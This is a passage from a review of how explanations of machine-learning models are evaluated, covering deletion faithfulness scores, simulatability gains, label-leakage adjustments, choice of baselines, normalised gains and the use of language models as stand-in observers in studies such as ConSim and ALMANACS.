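Colin and colleagues tested whether Deletion scores predict how much explanations help people. They recruited 1,150 online workers and compared six attribution methods on three tasks, with about 30 people in each condition. In each of three rounds, a worker studied five images with the model's outputs and heatmaps of the important regions, then predicted the outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. Another group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, in case any heatmap made people pay more attention.

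The heatmaps helped most with a model that told huskies from wolves by the background. In the last session, people correctly predicted the model's decisions 63% of the time without explanations and 84% with Grad-CAM, one of the six methods. When the images showed leaves from two plant families, the best method raised people's accuracy from 79% to 86%. When they showed two species of fox, no method beat the baseline. Heatmaps unrelated to the model gave no significant benefit on any task.

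Deletion scores did not predict these results. Where explanations helped, some of the least useful methods scored among the best on faithfulness, and low scores could not explain the failure on foxes. The comparison covers only 18 combinations of method and task, too few to tell whether the relationship is absent or slightly negative.

Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image influences a model's decision, but not which feature of that part matters. If the important region is an animal's ears, the observer still doesn't know whether their width or their pointedness determines the label. The finding that methods were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked alike in both classes, as with the foxes, supports this idea. But Colin and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

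Another possibility is that Deletion measures faithfulness badly. Removing pixels or words produces inputs unlike anything the model saw in training, and its confidence may fall for that reason alone. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) shows how much this matters for language models. Its test keeps the 20% of words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much of the model's confidence in its answer remains, then does the same with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

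The way experimenters remove the remaining words can reverse the verdict. One explanation method, applied to Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, had a win rate of 86.4% when the experimenters deleted the other words and 42.6% when they replaced them with text from other examples. Depending on which test they ran, an evaluator would have called the explanations either highly faithful or worse than random.

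Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with plausibility, which they measured as the overlap between the words an explanation highlights and the words people had marked as reasons. Across three language models and two explanation methods, all six correlations lay between −0.02 and +0.03. Each used 351 to 493 examples, giving a 95% margin of about 0.1 either way, so the data are consistent with only a weak correlation or none.

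This is the most precise of the null results, but it concerns a different relationship from the one Chen and colleagues examined. Nobody rated an explanation or predicted an output, and the models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. The result supports the view that plausibility and faithfulness need to be measured separately. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026) reached a similar conclusion in experiments on models that can exploit misleading shortcuts. Training methods that made the explanations more plausible improved their faithfulness less consistently.

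### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

An explanation that helps people predict a model may not help them oversee it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, that measured these two effects separately. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that added up weighted features. Some saw a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw a version with eight. Half of each group saw the weights, and the other half saw the model as a black box. The model gave everyone the same price estimates, so only the presentation differed.

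Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. As expected, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's output. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. Following them more closely would have improved the participants' estimates, since the model was more accurate than they were.

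The more worrying result came from an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

The experiments show that a presentation can help people predict a model without helping them detect its errors. They do not show that being good at predicting a model makes people worse at correcting it. The finding about errors pools everyone who saw weights, and those who saw all eight were the worst at guessing the model's output.

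This probably happened because the details of the formula drew attention away from the apartment. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate each price before they saw the model, those who then saw the weights corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared.

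A formula with two features is about as easy to predict as a model can be, so the result doesn't depend on the model being hard to understand. Nobody can lay out a language model's weights in this way, but its explanations can also distract people from its errors. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found language models' self-explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. A prediction test would not detect this failure, because an observer scores a point for predicting the model's wrong answer whether or not she realises it is wrong.

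## What should an explanation be compared with?

A simulatability gain depends as much on how well the observer predicts without the explanation as on the explanation. Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans and write to the applicants. Investigators ask the model to explain its decisions, alter each application slightly, and have an observer predict the new decisions. With the explanations, the observer gets 82 of 100 right. The table uses invented figures to show how large the gain is against six baselines.

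| Baseline | Correct | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| No information: guessing without seeing the application | 50 | 32 |
| The altered application alone | 62 | 20 |
| The altered application, plus the original one and its decision | 70 | 12 |
| All of that, plus the model's whole letter (the full transcript) | 76 | 6 |
| Another model's explanation of the same decision | 79 | 3 |
| Always predicting that the decision stays the same | 80 | 2 |

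Investigators testing the same explanations could report a great success if they used the first baseline and a failure if they used the last. The fairest comparison is usually with whatever the observer would have had anyway. A loan officer who already has the original file and letter gains 6 points from the explanations, not 32. The other baselines help show where a gain comes from.

### What the input gives away

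Observers can correctly predict many of a model's decisions without knowing anything about the model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model observers only a description of a classification task, the class names and the text to classify. On several datasets, the observers still predicted more than 70% of the target model's labels.

This is surprising because the target model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so an observer that always predicted the true label would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, an observer must match at least 40% of the target model's errors. Out of every 100 inputs, it can score at most 50 on those the model got right, so it needs at least 20 of the 50 the model got wrong. The same ambiguous texts probably mislead both models.

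Observers who score 70% with explanations might therefore have scored the same without them. A high baseline also leaves less room for explanations to improve the score. Poché and colleagues found the clearest gains on a dataset of emotions with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where the baseline was lower. They recommend including more of the target model's errors in the test, since errors show what is peculiar to that model. Such a test, however, no longer represents the inputs an observer would meet in everyday use.

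### Adjusting for label leakage

When observers predict the same output that is being explained, the explanation can give away the answer. Knowing what the observer can guess from the input does not solve this problem, called label leakage. For example, one multiple-choice question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. A model's explanation reads "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", so an observer can identify the model's answer without reading the question.

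Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that allows for both problems. Their observer was T5, a small language model that they trained to predict the target model's outputs. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that the same observer could make three predictions for each case:

- a = 1 if it predicts the output correctly from the input and the explanation, otherwise 0
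- b = 1 if it predicts the output correctly from the input alone, otherwise 0
- k = 1 if it predicts the output correctly from the explanation alone, otherwise 0

The difference a − b is the explanation's effect in one case. It is 1 if the explanation corrected the prediction, −1 if it spoiled it, and 0 if it made no difference. The value of k stands in for leakage: if the observer can name the output without seeing the input, the explanation has probably given it away. The score is the average effect in each group, followed by the plain average of the two:

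LAS₀ = average of (a − b) over the cases where k = 0

LAS₁ = average of (a − b) over the cases where k = 1

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Take 100 cases, of which 80 leak. Suppose explanations raise accuracy by 20 points in the leaking cases, which is 16 more correct predictions, and lower it by 5 points in the other 20, which is one fewer. Then

raw gain = (16 − 1) ÷ 100 = 15 points

LAS = ½ (20 − 5) = 7.5 points

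The adjustment can reverse a ranking based on raw accuracy. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, T5 predicted 92.3% of one model's answers when given that model's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given explanations people had written. The model's explanations were slightly better by raw accuracy, but their adjusted score was −1.3, give or take about 4 points, while the human explanations scored 14.7.

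Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself. They estimate that people's own explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time on these questions, and about 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. It is hard to explain choosing "exhaustion" without mentioning tiredness. But leakage distorts people's judgements. When online workers rated the explanations, the best predictor of their ratings was whether T5 could guess the answer from the explanation alone.

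### Should the two groups count equally?

Hase and colleagues gave the groups equal weight so that the larger one would not dominate. The adjustment comes entirely from this equal weighting. If each group counted in proportion to its size, the example would give 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−5) = 15, which is the raw gain.

Weighting the two groups equally shows how much the explanations would help if exactly half of them leaked and the effect in each group stayed the same. This makes it easier to compare two models whose explanations leak at different rates. But it doesn't show how much either model's explanations help an observer at that model's actual leak rate.

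It also gives a few cases a lot of influence. In the example, each non-leaking case counts four times as much as each leaking one, and if 97 of 100 cases leaked, it would count about 32 times as much. This makes the score unstable. For one model that nearly always leaked its answer, the margin of error was ±8.6 points, even though the test had almost 10,000 examples.

The score also doesn't remove the effect of leakage. The 20-point gain in the leaking group may come entirely from observers copying the answer, and half of that gain still counts toward the score. The grouping is also somewhat unreliable. With three options, an observer who learns nothing from an explanation will still guess the answer a third of the time, and the method will class those explanations as leaking. When three of the researchers took the observer's place for 600 cases, they agreed with T5 about leakage in 78% of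 them. In most of the disagreements, the researchers saw a leak and T5 did not.

When Hase and colleagues divided the cases into as many as 100 levels of leakage instead of two, their scores typically changed by less than a point. The choice of observer mattered more. On the sentence task, human explanations scored +4.3 with T5 as the observer and −1.1 with RoBERTa, another language model, and the margins of error do not overlap.

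Reporting the two effects separately, with the size of each group, would be more informative than any weighted average. In the example, the effects of +20 and −5 show that the explanations did harm when they didn't give the answer away, which a single score of 7.5 hides. As another safeguard, Poché and colleagues suggest including a dummy explanation that only leaks the label, since such a dummy beat every real method in their tests with anonymised class names.

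### Adding the model's original answer

Counterfactual simulation is a simpler remedy. Observers know the model's original answer whether or not they see the explanation, so an explanation that only repeats the answer gives them no new information. Mayne and colleagues used the original answer without an explanation as the baseline in their main experiment, in which language models made yes-or-no decisions about records.

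They also tried a weaker baseline, in which the observer saw only the altered record. They call this "no information", meaning none about the target model. A gain over it has two parts:

total gain = gain from seeing the original answer + further gain from the explanation

Only the gain from the explanation itself should count, and the gain from seeing the model's original answer can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models come in six sizes. When the baseline included the original answer, explanations from the smallest model helped observers least, raising their accuracy by 3.8 points, and the normalised gain rose steadily with model size. When the baseline included only the altered record, the smallest model ranked first.

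This happened because the model gave almost the same answer to every record in a dataset. An observer who knew nothing about the model would expect sensible decisions and often be wrong. Seeing one answer made the next much easier to predict, because it was likely to be the same. Under the weaker baseline, this improvement appeared to come from the explanation, although the answer alone would have been enough.

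The weaker baseline is reasonable for testing whether people should see a model's past decisions together with its explanations, but it cannot show whether the explanations themselves are any good.

### Normalising the gain

A gain from 65% to 75% corrects fewer than a third of the observer's errors, while a gain from 90% to 100% corrects all of them. To take account of this, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

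normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference overall, and a negative value means they made predictions worse overall. The next table gives the results for the five observers. The last two columns show how often the observer wrongly predicted a change when the target model's answer stayed the same.

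| Observer | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain | False changes without | False changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

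The normalised gain is (76.9 − 65.0) ÷ (100 − 65.0) = 34% for Qwen3-32B and (84.2 − 79.4) ÷ (100 − 79.4) = 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen's raw gain is about two and a half times Gemini's, and its normalised gain is about one and a half times as large. Normalising narrows the difference between observers but doesn't remove it, so a normalised gain still depends on the observer as well as the explanation.

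The formula also makes results less stable when the baseline is high. If an observer starts at 95%, a chance difference of one point changes the normalised gain by 20 points. No improvement can exceed +100%, but a fall from 95% to 85% gives −200%.

### Stronger observers need explanations less

According to the table, Gemini 3 Flash predicted better without explanations (79.4%) than Qwen3-32B did with them (76.9%), so an investigator might do better to find a stronger observer than to collect explanations.

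But the two samples differ in size and probably in coverage. Qwen made about 122,200 predictions and Gemini about 19,700. The counts for each target model suggest that Qwen's predictions covered all 18 models and Gemini's only the three GPT-5 models. A rough correction using the averages for all five observers implies that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini together averaged about 77% without explanations across all 18 models, about the same as Qwen's score with them. It is safer to conclude that a strong observer without explanations does about as well as a weak one with them. The difference between their baselines remains large after this correction.

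*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports the same pattern for two language-model observers. Explanations raised the weaker observer's score by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. On follow-up questions that supplied background facts, the stronger observer scored 62.7% without explanations and the weaker one scored 40.5%, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. The observers could decline to predict, and this probably counted against them, so part of the weaker observer's gain may come from answering more often rather than from understanding the model better.

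A gain measured with a weak observer may not carry over to a strong one. Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations from models they had trained to explain themselves helped weak observers but misled strong ones. Investigators should therefore choose an observer about as capable as whoever will use the explanations, or report results for several.

### The ceiling set by randomness

The formula assumes that a perfect explanation would allow perfect prediction, but a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model answers yes nine times out of ten, an observer's best strategy is to always predict yes, which will be right 90% of the time.

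Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two target models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B. They asked each model the same questions many times, then calculated the score of an ideal observer who always predicts the model's most common answer. The highest possible normalised gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with measured gains of 35.6% and 34.9%.

These ceilings apply to the normalised gain, so the limits on accuracy are higher. Observers correctly predicted about 71% of each model's answers without explanations. A ceiling of 77.8% means that they could correct at most 77.8% of the remaining 29 points of error, for an accuracy of about 94%. For Gemma, the corresponding accuracy limit is about 97%.

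The ceiling also changes the comparison between the two models. Their normalised gains are almost equal, but Qwen's explanations achieved about 46% of the possible improvement and Gemma's about 38%. When a target model's answers vary a lot, dividing by the possible improvement is fairer than dividing by the whole remaining error.

Both models fell far short of their ceilings, so randomness does not account for most of the observers' remaining errors. It also does not fully excuse the explanations. Mayne and colleagues point out that a perfectly faithful explanation would mention that the model might have answered differently, and they never saw one that properly did so.

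### Is the observer just learning to predict "no change"?

Before seeing explanations, all five observers predicted too often that the target model would change its answer. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 38.8% of the time. An observer shown two records that differ in one or two details may assume that those details matter. Explanations cut false predictions of change by about half for the three weaker observers and by about a third for the two stronger ones.

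Mayne and colleagues count this in the explanations' favour because the explanations correct a systematic bias. But the correction could happen in two ways. The observer may learn that the model gives little weight to, say, a patient's age, and correctly conclude that changing the age won't change the model's answer. Or a long, confident argument for the original answer may make that answer seem more settled, whatever the argument contains, in which case the correction doesn't come from learning about the model.

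The share of answers that really stayed the same would help to separate these possibilities. Call it s. An observer's overall accuracy combines its performance on the answers that stayed the same and those that changed:

accuracy = s × (1 − false-change rate) + (1 − s) × accuracy on changed answers

The published accuracies and false-change rates do not fix s, but they show what each value would imply. For Qwen3-32B as observer:

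| If this share of answers stayed the same | Correct on changed answers, without explanations | Correct on changed answers, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 74% |
| 65% | 72% | 72% |
| 80% | 80% | 66% |

If half of the answers stayed the same, explanations helped Qwen predict both those that changed and those that didn't, as real information about the model should. If 80% stayed the same, explanations made Qwen considerably worse at spotting changes, and its gain came entirely from predicting "no change" more often. Explanations switch from helping to hurting at spotting changes when about 65% of answers stay the same for Qwen, and between 63% and 89% for the other observers.

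The same number is the score of the simplest baseline, which predicts "no change" every time. If 80% of the answers stayed the same, this baseline would beat Qwen with explanations and roughly match Gemini without them. The share of unchanged answers cannot be much above 90%, because Qwen's false changes alone would then exceed its total errors. The possible range is still wide, so the size of the gain alone does not show how much the observers learned about the target models.

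Observers can also make the opposite mistake. Those in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tended to repeat the model's original answer, and GPT-4's explanations made them do so less often in 26 of 28 comparisons. The largest falls, of 20 and 24 points, were for the weaker observer on follow-up questions that overturned an assumption in the original question. Repeating the answer is sometimes correct, so these falls aren't improvements in themselves, but they show that explanations don't always push observers towards "no change". The direction of the effect probably depends on how the investigators altered the inputs.

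The best way to prevent an observer from scoring well by always giving the same answer is to test it on similar numbers of true and false claims. Karvonen and colleagues had observers judge 1,294 claims that a specific edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. There were 682 true claims and 612 false ones, so an observer who always predicted "no change" would score only 47%.

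This balance affected the verdict on one of the tested tools, a natural language autoencoder. Its descriptions of the model's activations made the observer more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. The observer's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. On the nearly balanced test, overall accuracy therefore fell by about 2 points. If 80% of the claims had been false, the same changes would have raised it by 3.6 points, and the tool would have looked useful.

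Researchers can also give the comparison group a different explanation instead of none. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* includes a baseline of randomly chosen features, which controls for the effect of seeing any explanation at all. A stricter control is another model's explanation of the same answer, which may sound just as fluent and confident but cannot draw on how the target model reached its decision. Mayne and colleagues found that these substitutes provided most of the benefit, though the models' own explanations helped slightly more.

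### Comparing with the full transcript

Someone investigating a language model's behaviour can usually read the whole prompt and the model's whole reply, not just its final answer. Karvonen and colleagues therefore gave their comparison observer the full transcript, so that a tool would get credit only for what a careful reader could not work out from it.

A second reason for measuring improvement over a baseline was that the best possible score was unknown. The effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt, and nobody knows how many such edits there are. The researchers therefore could not say how close an observer came to the best score, but they could still compare tools by how much each one improved predictions over the transcript alone.

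A further analysis of the autoencoder shows how much this baseline matters. A language model searched the tool's descriptions for hints supporting each claim, without knowing which claims were true. It found at least one hint for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so the descriptions did contain relevant information.

Karvonen and colleagues measured the hints' usefulness by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, the hints alone scored 0.60, and an observer with only the transcript scored 0.77. Adding the hints to that observer's predictions raised the score by 0.001. The tool's hints were better than guessing, but nearly all the useful information in them was already available to anyone who read the transcript.

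Whether the transcript is the right baseline depends on the purpose. A refused applicant may have only the bank's letter, and an official with thousands of cases to review may have no time to read each transcript. A short explanation is useful to them even if it only repeats what a careful reader could have found. An investigator who wants to know whether a tool reveals anything new about a model should use the full transcript as the baseline, and give it to an observer capable of understanding it.

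## Can a language model stand in for the human observer?

Most recent prediction tests use language models as observers because people are slow and expensive. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) needed ten people working 40 hours each to get human predictions on 1,848 prompts. *ConSim* (Poché and colleagues) sent 24,560 prompts to GPT-4o-mini, each asking for 20 predictions, for about $7. At that price, researchers can compare dozens of explanation methods and detect differences of one or two percentage points, far too small to detect with a few dozen students.

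A language model differs from a human participant in ways that affect the result. It can keep track of long lists of numbers, and it often knows the task already. A good score therefore shows that the model can get something useful out of an explanation, but not that a person could. This difference matters a great deal if the explanations are for a person, such as a loan officer, but not if they are for another AI system.

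### Observers trained for the job

The first substitutes were models trained to imitate the target. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained small language models as observers to predict a film-review classifier's labels. During training, each review came with highlights marking the 10% of its words that an attribution method ranked highest. The researchers either pushed the observer to attend to the highlighted words or made it predict which words were highlighted. At test time, the observer received new reviews without highlights.

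This design makes label leakage useless. Pruthi and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that highlighted the first few words of positive reviews and the next few words of negative ones. Anyone who saw these highlights at test time could tell the label from their position, but showing them in training lowered one observer's accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8%. Highlights based on the classifier's attention weights raised the same observer's accuracy to 93.9%, and LIME's highlights left it almost unchanged at 91.3%. Observers of different designs ranked the methods fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement.

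Pruthi and colleagues then tried the test on 30 online workers. Each studied 40 reviews with explanations, then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 reviews without them. The workers scored 69% after seeing attention highlights, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlights. With about ten people per group, these differences could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people and models disagree, but it also gives no reason to think that the models' ranking holds for people.

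*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) nevertheless cites this work as if it had shown that an automated observer can stand in for human understanding. The paper then uses a trained observer to estimate how useful explanations are to people.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) gave trained observers a more modest role, screening explanation methods before a user study. They compared their observer with the students Hase and Bansal had tested on the income model.

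| Explanation | Trained observer, 16 examples | Trained observer, 1,000 examples | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| None | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |

The order is the same in every column, but this is weak evidence. Three conditions will fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and the students' margins of error overlap. The trained observer also had an easier task, because it saw an explanation for the same input whose output it had to predict, while the students saw explanations only for other inputs. LIME fits a simple formula that imitates the target model near one input, so the formula's weights come close to revealing the output. The perfect score probably comes more from label leakage than from a better understanding of the model.

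A second comparison is more convincing. Observers had to say whether a model's output would rise if one feature of the input increased. With 1,000 training examples, the trained observer scored 99.7% with LIME and between 60% and 65% with two other kinds of explanation or none. Online workers, 20 per condition, averaged 69% with LIME and 41% to 49% otherwise. LIME was the only useful explanation for both the trained observer and the workers, and the difference among the workers was statistically significant. The workers' scores with LIME varied widely, apparently because many learned to use it and others did not.

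The order was reversed on a third task, detecting a fault in a model's training data, where the two other kinds of explanation were clearly more useful than LIME to both the trained observer and online workers. Chen, Johnson and colleagues conclude that a large gap between methods for the trained observer is likely to appear in people too, but a small one may not. They also warn against treating the trained observer's accuracy as a prediction of human accuracy.

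### A benchmark on which explanations did not help

Newer language models can act as observers without special training. In ALMANACS, GPT-4 is the observer and two much smaller language models are the targets. The targets answer yes-or-no questions about topics such as hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and power-seeking. These questions have no objectively correct answer, so GPT-4 can't score well merely by working out the right one. For each test question, GPT-4 receives the ten most similar examples with the target's responses and estimates the probability that the target will answer yes.

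Mills and colleagues scored these estimates by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target's real probability. If the real probability is y and the estimate is p, then

error = y × log(y ÷ p) + (1 − y) × log((1 − y) ÷ (1 − p))

A perfect estimate scores 0. An observer who says 50% when the real figure is 70% scores about 0.08.

None of the four kinds of explanation reliably improved GPT-4's predictions over the examples alone. The explanations were the target's own reasoning, similar questions that the target had answered differently, and lists of important words from two attribution methods. Without explanations, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 for one target and 0.08 for the other. With them, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first target and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second. The clearest improvement was on questions about sycophancy, where the similar questions with different answers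 reduced the error for one target from 0.19 to 0.15.

GPT-4 might have been unable to use explanations, so Mills and colleagues replaced the language model it was predicting with a five-variable formula that they could explain correctly. A vague description of the formula reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 can therefore use a good explanation, at least of something this simple. This makes it more likely that the explanations of the real models were the problem, though no one knows how well GPT-4 would use a correct explanation of a language model.

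The ten human observers answered a sample of the same questions. Overall, no method clearly helped them either. The results agree, but two imprecise measurements will often both fail to detect an effect. On hiring decisions, however, the target's reasoning and its most salient words helped people but not GPT-4. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on nearly every topic, with or without explanations. Mills and colleagues infer that their benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit than to show a false one.

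### ConSim and its ranking of concept methods

*ConSim* used language models to rank methods that extract concepts from a classifier's activations. It used the three-phase protocol, with 20 texts to study and 20 to predict. The classifier was wrong on half of the 40 texts. The observer saw each concept as a short list of words.

Poché and colleagues also ran the test with anonymised class names, replacing "surgeon", for example, with "Class_0". They did this because the observer could often label the texts about as well as the classifier without using any explanation. With the names hidden, the observer would have to learn what each class meant from the examples and concepts.

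The methods were ranked by how often each one beat each of the others under identical conditions. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds activations only by adding parts together, came first. Sparse autoencoders tied for second with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent patterns. Showing individual neurons as if they were concepts came fourth, and giving no explanation came fifth. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, which fit as much information as possible into a few directions, took the bottom two places. Two Gemini models, tested as observers on part of the data, produced similar rankings.

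Despite this encouraging consistency, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the real class names was about the same whether or not it saw explanations. Explanations clearly helped only when the names were hidden. Poché and colleagues suspected that the observer was taking a shortcut, and two of them investigated this possibility with new colleagues in a replication the following year.

### The shortcut hypothesis

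The September 2026 replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, covered six datasets and tested feature attributions and written rationales as well as concept explanations. The observers were four open models with at most 15 billion parameters. The ranking of concept methods stayed broadly the same, with sparse autoencoders now first and the same two methods at the bottom.

The benefits were small, however. With real class names, concept explanations raised the accuracy of three observers by about one to three points over the matching baseline. Rationales didn't reliably help any observer, and the fourth observer, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most kinds of explanation. The gains may be small because the explanations contain little that the observer doesn't already know, or because the observer fails to use what they contain. Poché and colleagues propose the shortcut hypothesis,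 which is that observers mostly solve the classification task themselves and explanations only adjust the result slightly.

The most direct evidence is that observers scored more than 70% on several datasets when given only the task description and class names. This shows that an observer can do well without explanations, but not that it ignores the explanations it is given.

Predictions also changed little from prompt to prompt. Averaged over datasets and observers, any two kinds of prompt led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time, even when one contained examples and explanations and the other only class names. A shortcut would produce this agreement, but so could an observer that reads an explanation, finds that it supports the obvious answer and gives that answer. A small gain can also occur when many predictions change, because newly correct predictions can be offset by newly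 incorrect ones.

The shortcut is easier to see on the IMDB film reviews, where the observers judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's decisions. Given only the class names, every observer matched the review's true sentiment more than 90% of the time. Whatever the prompt contained, they matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, because the test deliberately included equal numbers of reviews that the classifier got right and wrong.

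The content of the explanations sometimes seemed to make no difference. For a model that told dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, the leading sparse-autoencoder concept for "dentist" included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". The explanation from singular value decomposition listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Observers averaged 71.2% with either method. They may have ignored both lists, or the sensible list may have added nothing new, since any language model already associates dentists with teeth.

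Poché and colleagues tested whether the observers had misunderstood their instructions, which asked them to assign a class to each text. They explicitly told one observer to reproduce another classifier's output, even where it disagreed, and its scores generally fell.

However, explanations helped most on the easily confused emotions, where prior knowledge is less useful. This fits the shortcut hypothesis, but it also suggests that observers do use explanations when they need them. Poché and colleagues therefore don't claim that explanations go unused. A check like the five-variable formula in ALMANACS would help, because if observers still ignored an explanation known to describe the classifier's peculiar mistakes, the problem would clearly be the observers.

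### Hiding the class names opens another shortcut

Anonymising the class names should stop observers from solving the task directly. To test this, Poché and colleagues created a dummy explanation (classes-as-concepts) that treats each class as its own concept. When the names are visible, the explanation is only that the class "surgeon" depends on the concept "surgeon". Observers' accuracy with this dummy was within 0.2 points of their accuracy with no explanation.

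When the class names are hidden, the same dummy states that "Class_0" depends on the concept "surgeon". The observer can then infer that "Class_0" means surgeon and go back to classifying the texts from its own knowledge. The dummy contains no information about how the classifier decides, yet it beat every real method. It scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than sparse autoencoders.

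This result casts doubt on the original ranking, because ConSim had separated the methods most clearly when the class names were hidden. Sparse autoencoders gained 11.6 points over no explanation in these tests, but a list such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" also identifies the hidden class, while "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" does not. A method could rank highly because its words are good clues to the class names, regardless of what they reveal about the classifier. The share of the 11.6 points that comes from such clues is unknown. Replacing the class names inside the explanations wouldn't remove the clues, since synonyms and related words would still identify the classes.

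Besides including more of the target model's errors and a dummy that leaks the labels, Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- use several observers, preferably capable ones, and report each one's results separately;
- repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance;
- choose new or difficult tasks that the observer can't solve from what it already knows.

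Their own observers were small and answered without reasoning first, so the shortcut may be weaker in the best current models. A stronger observer might follow the instruction to imitate a classifier more faithfully, but it would also know more about the task, which could make it rely on the shortcut more. Using several observers matters because an effect can reverse from one observer to another, as it did between the weak and strong observers that Karvonen and colleagues tested.

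### How well do people and models agree?

The main evidence *ConSim* cites that language models can replace participants is *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated a published user study with seven language models in place of people. The study compared causal explanations ("because he drank five units") with counterfactual ones ("if he had drunk less, he would have been under the limit"). One app judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, a familiar subject, and another judged whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's output on new cases without explanations, and stated their confidence.

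For each of the three tasks, the original study tested whether familiarity mattered, whether the kind of explanation mattered, and whether the two interacted. The two best language models each matched the human result in six of these nine tests. One of them, Qwen 2 72B, matched all three for prediction but only three of the six for helpfulness and confidence. This is encouraging for using models in prediction tasks, which don't require them to imitate human feelings.

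But the evidence comes from a single study of two similar kinds of explanation, and the original results may have been in the models' training data. The agreement is also in the direction of effects, not their size. Qwen's average accuracy differed noticeably from people's, especially on the chemicals. Larger models did not always agree better with people, as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did so more often than the 70-billion-parameter version. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues expect the approach to struggle in domains outside a model's training data. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues more generally that language models cannot stand in for participants in situations too far from their training data. New kinds of explanation could well create such situations.

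People may not gain as much from an explanation as a trained observer does. When Chen, Johnson and colleagues asked observers to predict whether a model's output would rise, LIME raised the accuracy of the observer trained on 1,000 examples by 39 points, but raised online workers' accuracy by only 21.

Researchers can check how well a language model agrees with people on their own task before they automate it. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), people judged what each explanation implied about the explained model's output on a related request. The investigators gave GPT-4 Turbo similar instructions and compared its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, then used it for a larger evaluation. Agreement on individual judgements doesn't establish that people and models would rank explanation methods in the same order, which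 is what most users of automated tests want to know. *ConSim* acknowledges that there is "no actual proof" of this for its own ranking. Testing it would require giving people the same texts, examples and concepts as the model, with enough participants to detect differences of a few points.

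## Do language models' own explanations help others predict them?

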